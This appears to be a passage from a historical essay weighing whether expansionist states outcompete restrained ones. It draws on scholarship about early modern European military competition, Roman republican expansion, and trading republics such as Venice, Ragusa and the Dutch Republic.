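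Both rulers in the model value the prize equally, so it does not compare an eager conqueror with a reluctant one. If one ruler valued victory at 200 and the other at 100, and both had a cost of 1, the more eager ruler would spend twice as much and win two wars in three. Eagerness for conquest would then be an advantage in war, but the two rulers together would spend about 67, compared with 50 if both valued victory at 100.

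### The falling price of guns

If war taught Europeans to make better weapons, guns should have become cheaper relative to the labour and materials that went into them. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) tests this with prices from England, France and Germany. English gunmakers became about 0.8 percent more efficient each year at making pistols between 1556 and 1706. At that rate, the same labour and materials would produce more than three times as many pistols in 1706 as in 1556. French cannon makers improved by 0.6 percent a year from 1463 to 1785, whereas other large sectors of pre-industrial economies rarely improved by more than 0.1 percent a year for long.

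The records from Frankfurt show most directly how gunmakers learned. Between 1399 and 1431, the efficiency of handgun production there rose by 3 percent a year as metalworkers found that they could use less copper. Discovering this was risky because early guns often exploded.

Armies also learned to use guns better. Around 1600, a French infantry unit averaged one successful shot per man every five minutes, partly because more than half the men carried pikes. By 1750 the average was two shots a minute. The bayonet had made pikemen unnecessary, and soldiers could reload faster with ramrods and paper cartridges.

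There is much less evidence that Europe pulled ahead of Asia. In the early seventeenth century, Chinese muskets cost three to nine times as much as English and French ones, relative to the price of food. But the Chinese figures are two estimates by Xu Guangqi, an official who wanted the army to adopt Western weapons, and Europe's higher food prices make its guns look cheaper in this comparison.

The movement of experts is better evidence. Ottoman, Indian and Chinese rulers all employed Europeans to help make or use guns, while little military expertise moved the other way. However, hiring Europeans also let Asian rulers buy some of Europe's advantage. By one account, India had about 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries in 1565.

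### A continent without an empire

Hoffman's tournament would have ended if one ruler had unified Europe. The fractured-land model attributes Europe's division to its terrain, but Hoffman gives a large role to the popes, who worked for centuries to stop any emperor from dominating western Europe. Popes encouraged powerful vassals to abandon the emperors, and in 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated Emperor Henry IV. No other major religion in Eurasia had a clergy both well organised and independent of the state.

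European kings were often related, so they might have spared one another after a victory. Hoffman tested this idea with 595 war outcomes from 1500 to 1789. Defeat made a ruler more likely to lose his throne, but the rulers of great powers in western Europe were about as likely to keep their thrones after a defeat as those elsewhere in Eurasia. He thinks victors everywhere usually left large countries alone because occupying and taxing them would have been too difficult.

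The historian Walter Scheidel puts even more weight on Europe's division. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), he argues that the fall of the Roman Empire was the best thing that ever happened to Europe, because Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon all failed to build a lasting equivalent. In a divided continent, a ruler who needed money had to bargain with merchants and nobles, and people whom one court turned away could try another. Columbus, for instance, won Castile's support after failing to persuade the king of Portugal.

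Scheidel's argument complicates the claim that expansionist states outcompete restrained ones. Rome was the most successful conqueror in European history, but on his account Europe became rich because no later power could repeat Rome's conquests. If Hoffman is also right, Europeans were better able to conquer other continents because none of them could conquer Europe.

In *The Great Escape* (2020), Turchin reviews Scheidel's book and interprets its argument as a case of cultural multilevel selection. In his reading, the threat of conquest forced Europe's rulers, nobles and commoners to compromise, and polities that could not compromise disappeared, as Poland-Lithuania did. Turchin calls elimination the most powerful form of this selection but thinks polities more often changed by copying successful rivals.

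Hoffman's evidence suggests that rulers copied weapons more readily than institutions. In the eighteenth century, France sent shipwrights to Britain to report on its navy. But French kings did not want a parliament with the British Parliament's powers over taxes and borrowing, even though those powers helped Britain pay for its wars. Turchin's theory therefore explains the spread of cannon better than the spread of compromise between rulers and subjects.

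Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) points out that it is hard to say which cause was decisive because regions also influenced one another. Rivalry within Europe might have had much smaller effects if gunpowder had not arrived from China. There is also only one western Europe, so nobody can check whether other regions that stayed divided for a thousand years after their empire fell would have industrialised or conquered the world.

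### Trading on local rulers' terms

The political scientist Jason Sharman objects that Europe's military advances had little to do with its early expansion. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that the large, drilled armies that fought Europe's wars did not take part in its expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Small bands of adventurers and chartered trading companies led the expansion instead. They relied on local allies and usually deferred to the powerful states they met.

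The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, and four years later it had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a large fine. In Japan, the Dutch accepted confinement to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour to keep trading. They lost their colony on Taiwan in 1662 to Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander whom Europeans called Koxinga.

Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that the greatest conquerors of the period were Asian empires. The Mughals controlled most of India by 1700. The Qing dynasty came from Manchuria, conquered China in the seventeenth century, and by 1759 had extended its rule deep into Central Asia. Sharman thinks Europeans dominated the oceans largely because Asia's land empires had little interest in war and trade at sea.

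Sharman's case is strong for the major states of Asia and Africa, but European weapons mattered on some coasts. The Portuguese captured the port of Malacca in 1511 although the defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one. In 1568, the fortress they built there withstood a siege by a force ten times as large as the Portuguese and their allies combined. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* notes that the Philippines are another partial exception, since Spain established deeper control there than other Europeans then had elsewhere in Asia.

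Hoffman and Sharman can also both be right because they often describe different places. Most of the overseas territory in Hoffman's figure for 1800 was in the Americas, where disease and local allies helped the conquerors. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether a European army could have defeated the Mughals or the Qing at their height. Hoffman accepts that European guns had limited effect in India at first, because highly mobile cavalry did much of the fighting. The guns became much more effective in the late eighteenth century, when European officers brought lighter field artillery.

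Sharman's objection is a serious challenge to theories of European military superiority, but it does not show that restraint was a better strategy than expansion. The Mughals and the Qing were also expansionists, and their success adds to the evidence that conquest could benefit a state. The Europeans who deferred to them were not exercising restraint, because they had no realistic prospect of conquering such empires.

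### Appetite, capacity and timing

Scholars disagree about whether Europeans wanted conquest more than other peoples did. Hoffman thinks that western Europe's warlike values developed in the centuries after Rome fell, when the region had no strong states. In his account, bands of warriors fought for loot and honour, and successful bands destroyed their neighbours or inspired others to imitate them, much as in Choi and Bowles's simulation. He uses the New Guinea research to estimate that such values need 500 to 1,000 years to develop. His direct evidence from Europe is modest. He notes that warriors increasingly had themselves buried with their weapons, and that the Roman historian Tacitus reported that Germanic peoples executed cowards.

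These values were not unique to Europe. Hoffman acknowledges that Indians and Japanese also prized honour in battle, and that Genghis Khan treasured victory. Such values therefore can't by themselves explain why Europeans conquered other continents and the Japanese did not. Where rulers wanted to conquer may have mattered more than how much they wanted to. If Sharman is right about the sea, the Mughals and the Qing wanted conquest as much as the Portuguese did, but on land.

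Rulers' ambitions are also only a partial explanation of the conquests. After Francisco Pizarro and his 167 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, they extorted a ransom that Hoffman values at more than 250 years of a Spanish labourer's wages per man. Rewards that large could attract many adventurers even if their king had no plan to conquer Peru.

Hoffman and Sharman disagree more sharply about capacity. Hoffman argues that Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons was already a major advantage overseas by the sixteenth century, whereas Sharman sees no general European military superiority until much later. Europe's advantage in the late nineteenth century is much less disputed. In 1893, 700 Europeans with machine guns defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors in what is now Zimbabwe, even though the Ndebele had rifles. Medicine also helped the Europeans. Between 1823 and 1836, about 97 percent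 of British soldiers in West Africa died or had to leave the army, but by 1909–1913 annual deaths had fallen below 1 percent.

Which expansionists appear to have won depends on the date chosen. The Asian empires look the most successful in 1700, and the Europeans do in 1914. By 1980, nearly all British and French overseas colonies were independent. In *How Asia ruled the world*, a review of Sharman's book, Mikhail stresses that Sharman deliberately continues the story to the present, which lets Sharman conclude that "Europeans didn't win in the end: Their empires fell". But an empire that lasted two centuries may have changed the world even if it eventually fell, so its fall is clearer evidence that expansion didn't ensure survival than that it didn't bring influence.

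### What the empires cost and how they ended

Ordinary Europeans prospered less from conquest than one might expect from the size of their empires. Much of the silver that Spain took from the Americas paid for more wars in Europe. Soldiers' looting and violence could reduce a region's farm productivity by 25 percent for as long as a generation. Hoffman cites research finding that the British Empire made no profit between 1880 and 1912 and needed a subsidy. Its main financial effect in Britain was to transfer income from middle-class taxpayers to the upper classes.

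Some economic historians think the earlier conquests were indirectly profitable because they helped start the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen argues that naval victories gave Britain a large share of intercontinental trade, which raised wages in its cities and encouraged inventors to replace expensive workers with machines. Using Allen's statistical model, Hoffman calculated that without trade with Asia and the West Indies, British wages would have been no higher in 1800 than in 1700. But if France had won the wars and gained as much trade as Britain did, French wages would have risen by only 2 percent, because France had nearly three times as many people to share the benefit.

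So even this model does not support a general rule that conquest makes countries rich. Hoffman also doubts that high wages explain Britain's inventions. If they did, French workers should have moved to England for better pay, but skilled workers mostly moved from England to France. He gives more credit to the skills of British mechanics and to Britain's political institutions, although those institutions also helped it win wars.

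The conquered peoples suffered far more. Millions died or lived in slavery, and Hoffman finds it plausible, based on statistical evidence, that the slave trade still makes Africa poorer and that Spanish rule still causes poverty in Latin America. Empires may have brought some colonies useful crops, technology and education, but any gains came slowly, and he does not think they make up for the harm.

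Europe's colonial empires stopped growing after the First World War, partly because little land remained that was worth conquering. They collapsed after the Second World War, when Western Europe had lost much of its military power, nationalist movements made colonies harder to hold, and governments wanted to spend money on recovery and social programmes at home. British voters rarely paid much attention to the empire, but when a crisis broke out in a colony they opposed sending troops or money. Because the ability and the willingness to keep colonies declined together, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

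Losing the colonies did not stop western Europe from growing rich. Its economies grew unusually fast in the 1950s and 1960s, when Britain, France and Belgium gave up most of their overseas territory. Portugal fought to keep its African colonies until 1974 and remained one of the poorest countries in the region. It had been poor long before those wars, so they were not the main cause of its poverty, but its colonies had not made it prosperous either. The United States also helped the other former imperial powers by protecting them and keeping its markets open to their goods.

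Decolonisation did not undo every conquest. India and most African countries regained independence under governments drawn from their own peoples. In the United States and most of Latin America, independence instead gave power mainly to the descendants of European settlers. Australia also remained under settler rule, and Russia still governs Siberia. In these places, Europeans had settled in large numbers after much of the earlier population was lost.

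## Whether Rome expanded through aggression or defence

Rome conquered most of its empire while it was a republic. When the Romans expelled their last king, around 509 BCE, their city held perhaps 820 square kilometres. By 264 BCE they held about 26,800 and had made allies of nearly every other state in peninsular Italy, and by about 130 BCE they controlled the whole Mediterranean basin. This growth supports the claim that expansionist states outcompete restrained ones only if the Romans were more eager for conquest than the peoples they defeated, and won for that reason.

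### Histories from the winning side

Most of the written evidence comes from Romans or their friends, and no history by a Carthaginian, Samnite or Etruscan survives. Polybius, the best source, was a Greek politician whom the Romans deported to Italy in 167 BCE. There he befriended Scipio Aemilianus, the general who later destroyed Carthage. Livy wrote under the emperor Augustus, more than 150 years after Hannibal's defeat, and his surviving narrative breaks off in 167 BCE.

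Augustus also set up an inscribed list of triumphs, the processions that celebrated a general's victory. John Rich, in *Fear, greed and glory* (1993), doubts that its early entries are authentic and notes that the years 155 to 129 BCE are missing. A second-century BCE law required a general to have killed 5,000 enemies before he could celebrate a triumph, and Rich suspects that most commanders would have had no scruples about claiming that number.

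Older inscriptions can be just as boastful. The epitaph of Scipio Barbatus, consul in 298 BCE, credits him with subduing all of Lucania, in southern Italy, but Livy writes that he fought that year in Etruria, far to the north. Archaeological evidence is less biased towards Rome, but traces of a town's destruction rarely show who started the war.

### Reluctant empire or habitual war

From the late nineteenth century until the 1970s, most historians thought Rome had expanded mainly to protect itself and its allies. Theodor Mommsen developed this view. Tenney Frank argued in 1914 that the Romans wanted to prevent any rival power from rising. Maurice Holleaux thought they entered the Greek world because they feared its kings, though he considered the fear irrational.

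The best evidence that Rome expanded in defence is its slowness to annex territory, but this is weak evidence of restraint because a state can dominate its neighbours without governing them. The Romans defeated Philip V of Macedon in 197 BCE and had withdrawn all their troops from Greece by 194 BCE. In 167 BCE they abolished the Macedonian monarchy but still did not make the country a province.

Cicero said that Rome won its empire by keeping faith with its allies and protecting itself. *Historia* magazine replies that Rome sometimes made alliances knowing that they would lead to war, as it did with Saguntum, the Spanish town that Hannibal attacked in 219 BCE.

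William Harris overturned the view that Rome expanded to defend itself in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome, 327–70 B.C.* (1979). He stressed that the Republic had very few years without fighting. The Romans closed the doors of the temple of Janus when they were at peace everywhere, and Livy knew of only one closure under the Republic, after the first war with Carthage.

Harris explained this record by what Romans gained from war. A young aristocrat had to serve in ten annual campaigns before he could stand for office, and military glory helped him reach the consulship, the highest regular post. Consuls served for a single year, so each had little time to win a victory. War also brought slaves and plunder. In 167 BCE, by Polybius's count, a Roman army enslaved 150,000 people in Epirus, in north-western Greece. In the same year, treasure from Macedon let the state stop taxing its citizens'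 property.

Rosenstein, in *Republican Rome*, describes how the gains from conquest kept the wars going. Conquered land gave poor citizens farms without taking any from the rich, and prosperous farmers could afford the equipment to fight in the next war. Defeated peoples often kept their freedom but lost some of their land, so they too had landless men who wanted a share of the next conquest. Rome's allies owed it soldiers rather than taxes, so Rome benefited fully from its alliances only when it was at war. If this is right, Rome's institutions favoured expansion, whatever individual senators wanted.

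### How steady the pressure was

A. N. Sherwin-White replied that Harris had overlooked the Senate's need to conserve manpower and aristocrats' efforts to stop their rivals from winning glory, both of which were reasons for caution. John North accepted much of Harris's picture of a militarist society but thought it hopeless to prove that Rome was the aggressor in every war. He doubted that rivalry restrained Rome much, because a faction that missed one command could hope for another the next year. Rich answers that Romans competed as individuals rather than in factions. Only about one consul in four celebrated a triumph in the second century BCE, so most ambitious men had reason to obstruct somebody else's war.

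Rich also measured how much Roman warfare fluctuated. Rome kept an average of 8.75 legions in service between 200 and 168 BCE, but 6.48 between 167 and 91 BCE. The number of triumphs fell from 1.15 to 0.6 a year between roughly the same periods. Most consuls after 167 BCE stayed in Italy, and few of those fought anyone, although the unconquered peoples of the Alps were close by. The provincial garrisons gave Rome frontiers to defend in several regions at once, so it no longer had to look for wars.

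These figures are good evidence against a constant drive to expand, but weaker evidence that the drive was small, since even in the quieter period Rome celebrated a triumph about every twenty months. Polybius also reports, as Rich acknowledges, that Rome attacked Dalmatia in the 150s BCE partly for fear that twelve years of peace would make the Italians soft.

### The crossing to Messana

Polybius's account of the events of 264 BCE can support either side. A band of Italian mercenaries, the Mamertines, had seized the Sicilian city of Messana (now Messina), killed or expelled its citizens and taken their wives. After King Hiero of Syracuse defeated them in battle, some of the Mamertines appealed to Carthage and others to Rome. Helping the Mamertines would have been embarrassing, because the Romans had just beheaded more than 300 of their own soldiers for doing the same thing to Rhegium, across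 the strait.

Polybius's *The Histories*, in its 1922 translation, reports that the Romans feared Carthage would take Messana and then Syracuse, "hemming them in on all sides". The Senate weighed this danger against the injustice of helping the Mamertines and did not approve the expedition, but the people did. Recent wars had worn them out, and their commanders promised that each of them would profit from plunder. The consul Appius Claudius then crossed to Sicily, which led to a war with Carthage that lasted until 241 BCE.

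Defenders of the older view can point to the fear of encirclement, and Harris's supporters can point to the plunder. The translation also matters. In the version that Perseus' *Rome Supports the Mamertines* reproduces, the Senate could not reach a decision, which is different from refusing. The commanders promised "manifest and important benefits" without mentioning plunder, but the Greek word can mean either benefits or plunder.

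Polybius's sources had their own biases. Arthur Eckstein's *Polybius on the Rôle of the Senate in the Crisis of 264* discusses Matthias Gelzer's theory that the contrast between a scrupulous Senate and a greedy people came from Fabius Pictor, a Roman senator and the first Roman to write a history of the city.

Rome's fear of Carthage is plausible, but Polybius probably exaggerates the grounds for it. He writes that Carthage already held much of Spain, but its main conquests there did not begin until 237 BCE. Joachim Molthagen notes that the surviving accounts of the fighting in Sicily mention Carthaginian troops only once before Rome made peace with Hiero of Syracuse in 263 BCE. The Romans spent most of that time fighting Syracuse, although their only fear about it had been that Carthage would conquer it next. However, Hiero had allied with Carthage and was besieging Messana, so attacking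 him was also a way to relieve the city.

The Romans may not have thought they were choosing a long war. Rich notes that the people voted on whether to send help to Messana, not on whether to declare war. Appius first tried to negotiate with both besiegers, and when they ignored him he fought them and then besieged Syracuse. Eckstein argues in *Senate and General* that commanders in the field often improvised Roman foreign policy like this. The officers in Anderson's cases did much the same for later empires.

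Polybius says the Romans in general were afraid and the voters were greedy, though many voters were probably both. He does not say whether they would have approved the expedition for either reason alone. The passage therefore doesn't establish whether Rome was aggressive, and even if it did, that would not explain how Rome won the war that followed.

### Were Rome's neighbours any different?

In *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006), Eckstein accepted that Rome was extremely warlike. His central objection was that Harris had not compared it closely with other ancient states. Athens was at war in two of every three years between 497 and 338 BCE, and there are forty known cases of Greek states being destroyed in the classical period. Eckstein found similar habits among the Etruscans, Samnites, Gauls and Carthaginians and in the Greek kingdoms of the east. Following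 Waltz's realism, he attributed these habits to a system in which no higher authority could protect any state.

Polybius, translated in Philip Harland's *Celts* (2022), describes how fear could build up in such a system. In 232 BCE the Romans took land they had seized from one Gallic people and divided it among Roman citizens. The neighbouring Boii concluded that Rome now meant to exterminate the Gauls, and joined another people in hiring warriors from beyond the Alps. Their invasion in 225 BCE terrified the Romans, who defeated it and then set out to drive the Gauls from the plain of the Po. Both sides had real reason to feel threatened, though the conflict ended with Rome holding the land.

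Eckstein's comparison matters for the strong claim because selection can favour belligerence only if states differ in it. If Rome, Carthage, Macedon and the Samnites all scored 0.9 for belligerence on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance in belligerence in the Price equation would be zero. Belligerence could not then explain why some fared better than others, however useful it was.

Aggression may still have been necessary for survival. Perhaps peaceful states had already disappeared by the time Polybius wrote, leaving only warlike ones to compete. Eckstein's evidence is compatible with this explanation but cannot test it, because all the states he compares were belligerent.

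Ancient states probably did differ somewhat in how warlike they were. Rome seems to have fought in more years than Athens did, though it also had far more territory and allies to fight over. The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s 2009 review accepts that Eckstein refuted the idea that exceptional militarism explains Rome's rise, but criticises him for making Rome look unusually moderate. By 295 BCE a large coalition of Italian peoples thought Rome dangerous enough to fight it together at Sentinum. The reviewer also notes that Eckstein stops at the end of the war with Antiochus III in 188 BCE. Later wars, such as the one that destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE, are harder to explain by fear, because by then Rome had no equal.

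### The men on the lists in 225 BCE

Eckstein attributes Rome's exceptional success to its treatment of outsiders. Greek cities generally reserved citizenship for people of the right descent, but Rome gave it to whole communities of other peoples, sometimes by force. After Rome crushed a revolt of its Latin allies in 338 BCE and made many of them citizens, it had a free population of perhaps 347,000. By 264 BCE it had around 900,000. Rosenstein thinks new citizens account for much of this growth, because farming populations of the time grew slowly. Allies and colonies nearly tripled the number of soldiers Rome could call on.

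When the Gauls invaded in 225 BCE, the Romans asked their allies for lists of men fit to fight. The table gives Polybius's figures for men on the lists, in addition to the armies already in the field and in reserve.

| People | Infantry | Cavalry |
|---|---|---|
| Romans and Campanians | 250,000 | 23,000 |
| Latins | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Samnites | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| Iapygians and Messapians | 50,000 | 16,000 |
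| Lucanians | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Marsi and three neighbouring peoples | 20,000 | 4,000 |

Polybius counted more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry, including the men already under arms. Roman citizens made up a little over two-fifths of the total. The Samnites, who had fought Rome for decades, were now counted on its side.

Dickinson College Commentaries' *Invasion of the Gauls, 225 BCE* reproduces a later Roman account that gives Rome 800,000 men and cites Fabius Pictor, who took part in the war. Polybius probably used Fabius too, so the two totals are probably not independent. Some historians also suspect that Polybius counted men twice if they were both on the lists and already serving. But the total would have to be many times too high for Rome to have had only as many men as an ordinary city-state.

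Hannibal's invasion seven years later tested these reserves. Rich cites a conservative estimate that Rome lost about 50,000 citizens, a sixth of its adult men, between 218 and 215 BCE. It still kept at least twenty legions in service every year from 214 to 206 BCE. In 500 BCE, Rome had at most 40,000 people and, in the same proportion, would have had about 12,000 adult men, roughly a quarter of the number it lost in those years. Capua and much of the south went over to Hannibal, but most of the allies stayed loyal.

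Rome's rivals could not absorb defeats like this. Philip V gave up his claims in Greece after about 13,000 of his men were killed or captured in a single battle in 197 BCE. In *Soldiers and Silver* (2020), Taylor compared the soldiers and revenues of Rome, Carthage, Macedon, Egypt and the Seleucid Empire, the kingdom of Antiochus III. Rome was the poorest of the five. Taylor concludes that states that conscripted heavily and taxed lightly raised larger and more successful armies than those that concentrated on revenue. In Europe after 1650, by contrast, Gennaioli and Voth found that the richer side usually won, so whether manpower or money matters more in war evidently depends on how armies are paid and equipped.

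Manpower does not fully explain Rome's victories, because the Romans were often outnumbered in decisive battles. Historian Bret Devereaux's *Phalanx's Twilight, Legion's Triumph* (ACOUP, 2024) argues that they had a mild but significant advantage in logistics, which let them fight further from home and keep armies in the field all year. As of July 2026, Taylor was still writing a book on the Roman army of 311 to 89 BCE that may clarify how much the quality of Rome's soldiers contributed.

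Incorporation explains Rome's success better than belligerence does, because Rome incorporated outsiders much more than its competitors did. But most of these people had first lost a war to Rome or joined it under threat, so incorporation largely depended on expansion. It made each conquest add to the strength available for the next. A restrained Rome with generous citizenship laws would have had fewer people to enrol, unless outsiders had asked to join.

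### A bargain between landowners

In *The Early Roman Expansion into Italy* (2019), the archaeologist Nicola Terrenato argues that Rome united the peninsula mainly through a "grand bargain" among landed families. Aristocrats in central Italy had long moved and married between cities, and they cared more about their own clans than about any state. Rome protected large landowners, demanded relatively little from the communities it absorbed, and let their leading families compete for office in Rome. A local noble could therefore gain more by bringing his city over to Rome than by defending it.

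Terrenato argues from physical evidence that Roman conquest often changed little. In remarks Architexturez published, he says excavators find little destruction in cities that ancient historians describe as sacked, and that local noble families kept using their tombs. He accepts that Rome took the Etruscan city of Veii and subdued the Samnites by force, but thinks such cases were comparatively rare. Most of the campaigns that Roman writers recorded were in a few areas, and much of Italy came under Roman control without any recorded violent conquest.

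If he is right, Rome grew partly by offering people better terms than they had elsewhere, as Brandenburg-Prussia did when it took in French Protestants. But the Italians had a narrower choice than the Protestants did. Roman violence helped to persuade nobles who opened negotiations after hearing what had happened to Veii, even though their own city had not been conquered. The continuity of tombs is compatible with either a free bargain or a surrender made out of fear.

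The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s 2019 review finds Terrenato's argument compelling but raises the question of whether ordinary people were as willing as their leaders to accept Roman rule. Ordinary people had to fill the military lists of 225 BCE. In the second century BCE, Italian allies supplied at least as many of Rome's soldiers as its citizens did, and at times twice as many, but had no vote on its wars. Many of the allies revolted in 91 BCE, and Rome ended the war partly by granting citizenship to communities that had stayed loyal or laid down their arms.

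## Trading republics that grew rich with little territory

Rome's main advantage was manpower, much of it gained through conquest. Venice, Genoa, Ragusa (now Dubrovnik, Croatia), the Hanseatic League of mostly German towns and the Dutch Republic had far fewer people than the largest states around them and made their living mainly from shipping, trade and finance. If they were restrained, their success is evidence that a polity can prosper for centuries without conquest.

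Nobody recorded these republics' incomes consistently, so comparisons of their wealth rely on whatever evidence survives. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* cites a convoy of five Venetian galleys that carried goods worth 460,000 ducats to Flanders in 1409. Havrylyshyn and Srzentić's *Economy of Ragusa, 1300 – 1800* (2014) estimates that Ragusa's merchant fleet grew from about 40 ships in 1325 to 200 in 1575. Most of the sizes in the table are also rough.

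| Republic | Survival | Size | Prosperity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | 9th century to 1797, when it surrendered to France | Over 40,000 km² and about 2 million people around 1550 | 460,000 ducats of goods in one convoy (1409) | Model for Ragusa's government |
| Genoa | About 1100 to 1797, with periods of French and Milanese rule; fell to a French-backed revolution | About 14,000 km² with Corsica, perhaps 400,000 people around 1600 | A leading lender to Spain, 1550s to 1620s | Early large-scale public debt |
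| Ragusa | 1358 to 1808, under larger states' protection; France occupied it in 1806 | 1,300 km² and 80,000–90,000 people around 1500 | About 200 ships in 1575 | Early quarantine law |
| Hanseatic League | Mid-1300s to 1669, when its towns held their last general meeting; never a sovereign state | No common territory; nearly 200 towns at various times | Much of the trade between the Baltic and the North Sea | Lübeck's town law, used in about 100 towns |
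| Dutch Republic | 1581 to 1795; fell to a French invasion and a revolution | About 30,000 km² in Europe and 1.9 million people in 1650 | Probably Europe's highest income per head in the 1600s | Public borrowing and joint-stock companies |

Most of these republics lasted far longer than ancient empires, which Arbesman found lasted 220 years on average. But they are famous partly because they lasted. Amalfi and Pisa were also rich Italian trading cities, but the Normans took Amalfi in the eleventh century and Florence took Pisa in 1406. Venice had about 20 times as many people as Ragusa and over 30 times as much land, so its territory was small only compared with that of states such as France.

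### How they lived beside larger powers

Water protected Venice and the Dutch Republic when their armies could not. In 1509 France, allied with the pope, Spain and the Holy Roman emperor, destroyed a Venetian army at Agnadello. The allies occupied most of Venice's mainland territory but could not take the city itself, which stood in a lagoon. They soon fell out, and by 1517 Venice had recovered most of what it had lost. In 1672 the Dutch stopped Louis XIV's army by flooding a belt of land in front of Amsterdam.

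Merchant governments could also borrow cheaply, partly because the people governing were often also the lenders. Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, notes that self-governing cities could long borrow more easily and at lower interest rates than larger states. This helped them hire the soldiers and ships they lacked.

Genoa made itself useful to a stronger power. From the 1550s its bankers lent the Spanish crown money to pay its armies, which gave Spain good reason to protect them. But the crown repeatedly suspended its payments, and the alliance made Spain's enemies hostile to Genoa. In 1684, when Spain was too weak to help, a French fleet bombarded the city.

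The Hanseatic towns usually put pressure on rulers by refusing to trade with them. An embargo on Flanders from 1358 to 1360 won their merchants better terms in Bruges. When King Valdemar IV of Denmark threatened their trade, they raised a fleet and defeated him. Under the Treaty of Stralsund (1370), they controlled four castles on the coast of what is now southern Sweden for fifteen years, then gave them back. Spruyt emphasises that the towns found it hard to keep acting together because each could ignore decisions it disliked.

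### What Ragusa bought from the sultans

Ragusa is the clearest case of a small state that bought its security. It depended on trade with the Balkans, which produced about a third of Europe's silver around 1400. Havrylyshyn and Srzentić cite an estimate that nearly half of that silver passed through Ragusa. The Ottoman Empire was then conquering the region, and by the 1480s it surrounded Ragusa on land.

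Wróbel's *The Legal Position of the Dubrovnik Republic against Turkey* describes how Ragusa reached terms with the Ottomans. In 1442 Sultan Murad II demanded 1,000 ducats, but Ragusa's diplomats persuaded him to take the payment as a gift of silverware, which looked less like submission. In return, Ragusan merchants could trade throughout his lands, even in wartime, for a duty of 2 percent on what they sold.

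Ragusa stopped paying tribute to the Ottomans during a crusade against them in 1443–1444, but the next sultan, Mehmed II, was harder to refuse. After he captured Serbia's main silver mines, Ragusa agreed in 1458 to pay 1,500 ducats a year. Mehmed raised the tribute to 10,000 by 1473. In 1480 Ragusa paid 15,000, made up of 12,500 in tribute and 2,500 in place of customs duties. Mehmed's successor, Bayezid II, dropped the customs payment and left the tribute at 12,500.

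This was affordable, at less than a sixth of a ducat for each of Ragusa's inhabitants. By the late 1400s, chartering a single Venetian merchant galley could cost 9,200 ducats, not including the crew's pay.

Ragusa's payments brought it large trading advantages. From 1505 its merchants paid a 2 percent export duty in Ottoman lands, while Muslim merchants paid 3 percent and Venetians and Florentines paid 4 or 5 percent. Neutrality was also profitable, because Ragusans could carry goods between enemies. While Venice and the Ottomans were at war, the number of ships leaving Ragusa for Venice rose from 25 in 1499 to 114 in 1502. In 1433 Ragusa had obtained a church council's permission to trade with Muslims, which protected its reputation in the West.

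Ragusa's bargain looks even better when compared with Venice's experience. Venice fought Mehmed II from 1463 to 1479, lost Negroponte, its main base in the Aegean, and had to promise 10,000 ducats a year for the right to trade, though Mehmed's successor, Bayezid II, soon cancelled the payment. But unlike Ragusa, Venice had colonies to defend, and it could not have bought the same peace without giving some of them up.

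Tribute did not guarantee safety. Venice paid the Ottomans 8,000 ducats a year for Cyprus, but they invaded the island anyway in 1570. Ragusa's privileges lapsed whenever a sultan died, and Ottoman officials often ignored them. In the 1480s, Ragusa tried to resist new duties by forbidding its merchants to trade in the empire, but it was too small for a boycott to hurt the Ottomans. From 1518, Selim I raised duties sharply in several cities. Wróbel thinks Selim's policy might eventually have led to annexation had he not died unexpectedly in 1520.

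Selim's son Suleiman was much friendlier. In 1521 he let Ragusa collect the duties itself in return for a fixed sum, which one historian puts at a sixth of what its merchants had paid before. Ragusa's survival depended on the sultan judging it more useful as a trading partner than as a province.

Venice, which had ruled Ragusa from 1205 to 1358, sometimes worried the Ragusans more than the Ottomans did. After the peace of 1699, Ragusa gave the Ottomans a strip of coast at each end of its territory to avoid sharing a border with Venice. One of these strips, at Neum, is now Bosnia's only outlet to the sea.

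### How restrained they were

Ragusa had few chances to conquer territory, because its army was tiny and its neighbours were usually stronger. It enlarged its territory between 1333 and 1427, mainly through purchases and grants from Balkan rulers. This is a good example of growth without conquest, but it is unclear whether Ragusa would have remained restrained if it had had Venice's fleet. Its commerce also did harm, since it traded in Slav slaves from the Balkans until it banned the trade in 1416, and may have continued for decades afterwards.

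The Hanseatic towns are a better example of restraint because they returned the Danish castles they had held. But conquest still helped create their trading network. Crusaders subdued the eastern Baltic coast in the thirteenth century, and German merchants settled in Riga and other towns there.

Venice was not restrained. In 1082 it won duty-free access to 23 Byzantine ports by lending the emperor its navy against the Normans, but in 1171 a later emperor arrested about 10,000 Venetians. In 1204 Venetian ships carried the Fourth Crusade to Constantinople, where the crusaders and Venetians sacked the city and divided much of the empire. Venice gained Crete and a chain of ports. Puga and Trefler, who focus on Venice's institutions, accept that this conquest "massively expanded Venetian trade". Venice also took Padua and Verona in 1405 and had pushed its border close to Milan by mid-century.

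Genoa behaved similarly where it could. It destroyed Pisa's fleet in 1284, and later held Corsica and the Aegean island of Chios.

The Dutch Republic sought little land from its European neighbours after it won independence from Spain, but its East India Company conquered land in Asia. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to enforce a monopoly on nutmeg. Perhaps 15,000 people lived there. Nearly all of them died, fled or became slaves, and the company brought in enslaved people to work on plantations.

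Force was especially rewarding in Banda because nutmeg grew almost nowhere else, so whoever held the islands could set the price. Baltic grain came from many ports, and no company could seize them all. For most of the seventeenth century, many more Dutch ships sailed in the Baltic trade than in the Asian trade. Much of the republic's wealth therefore did not depend on conquest, though it did depend on naval power. In 1658 the Dutch sent a fleet to stop Sweden from gaining control of the entrance to the Baltic.

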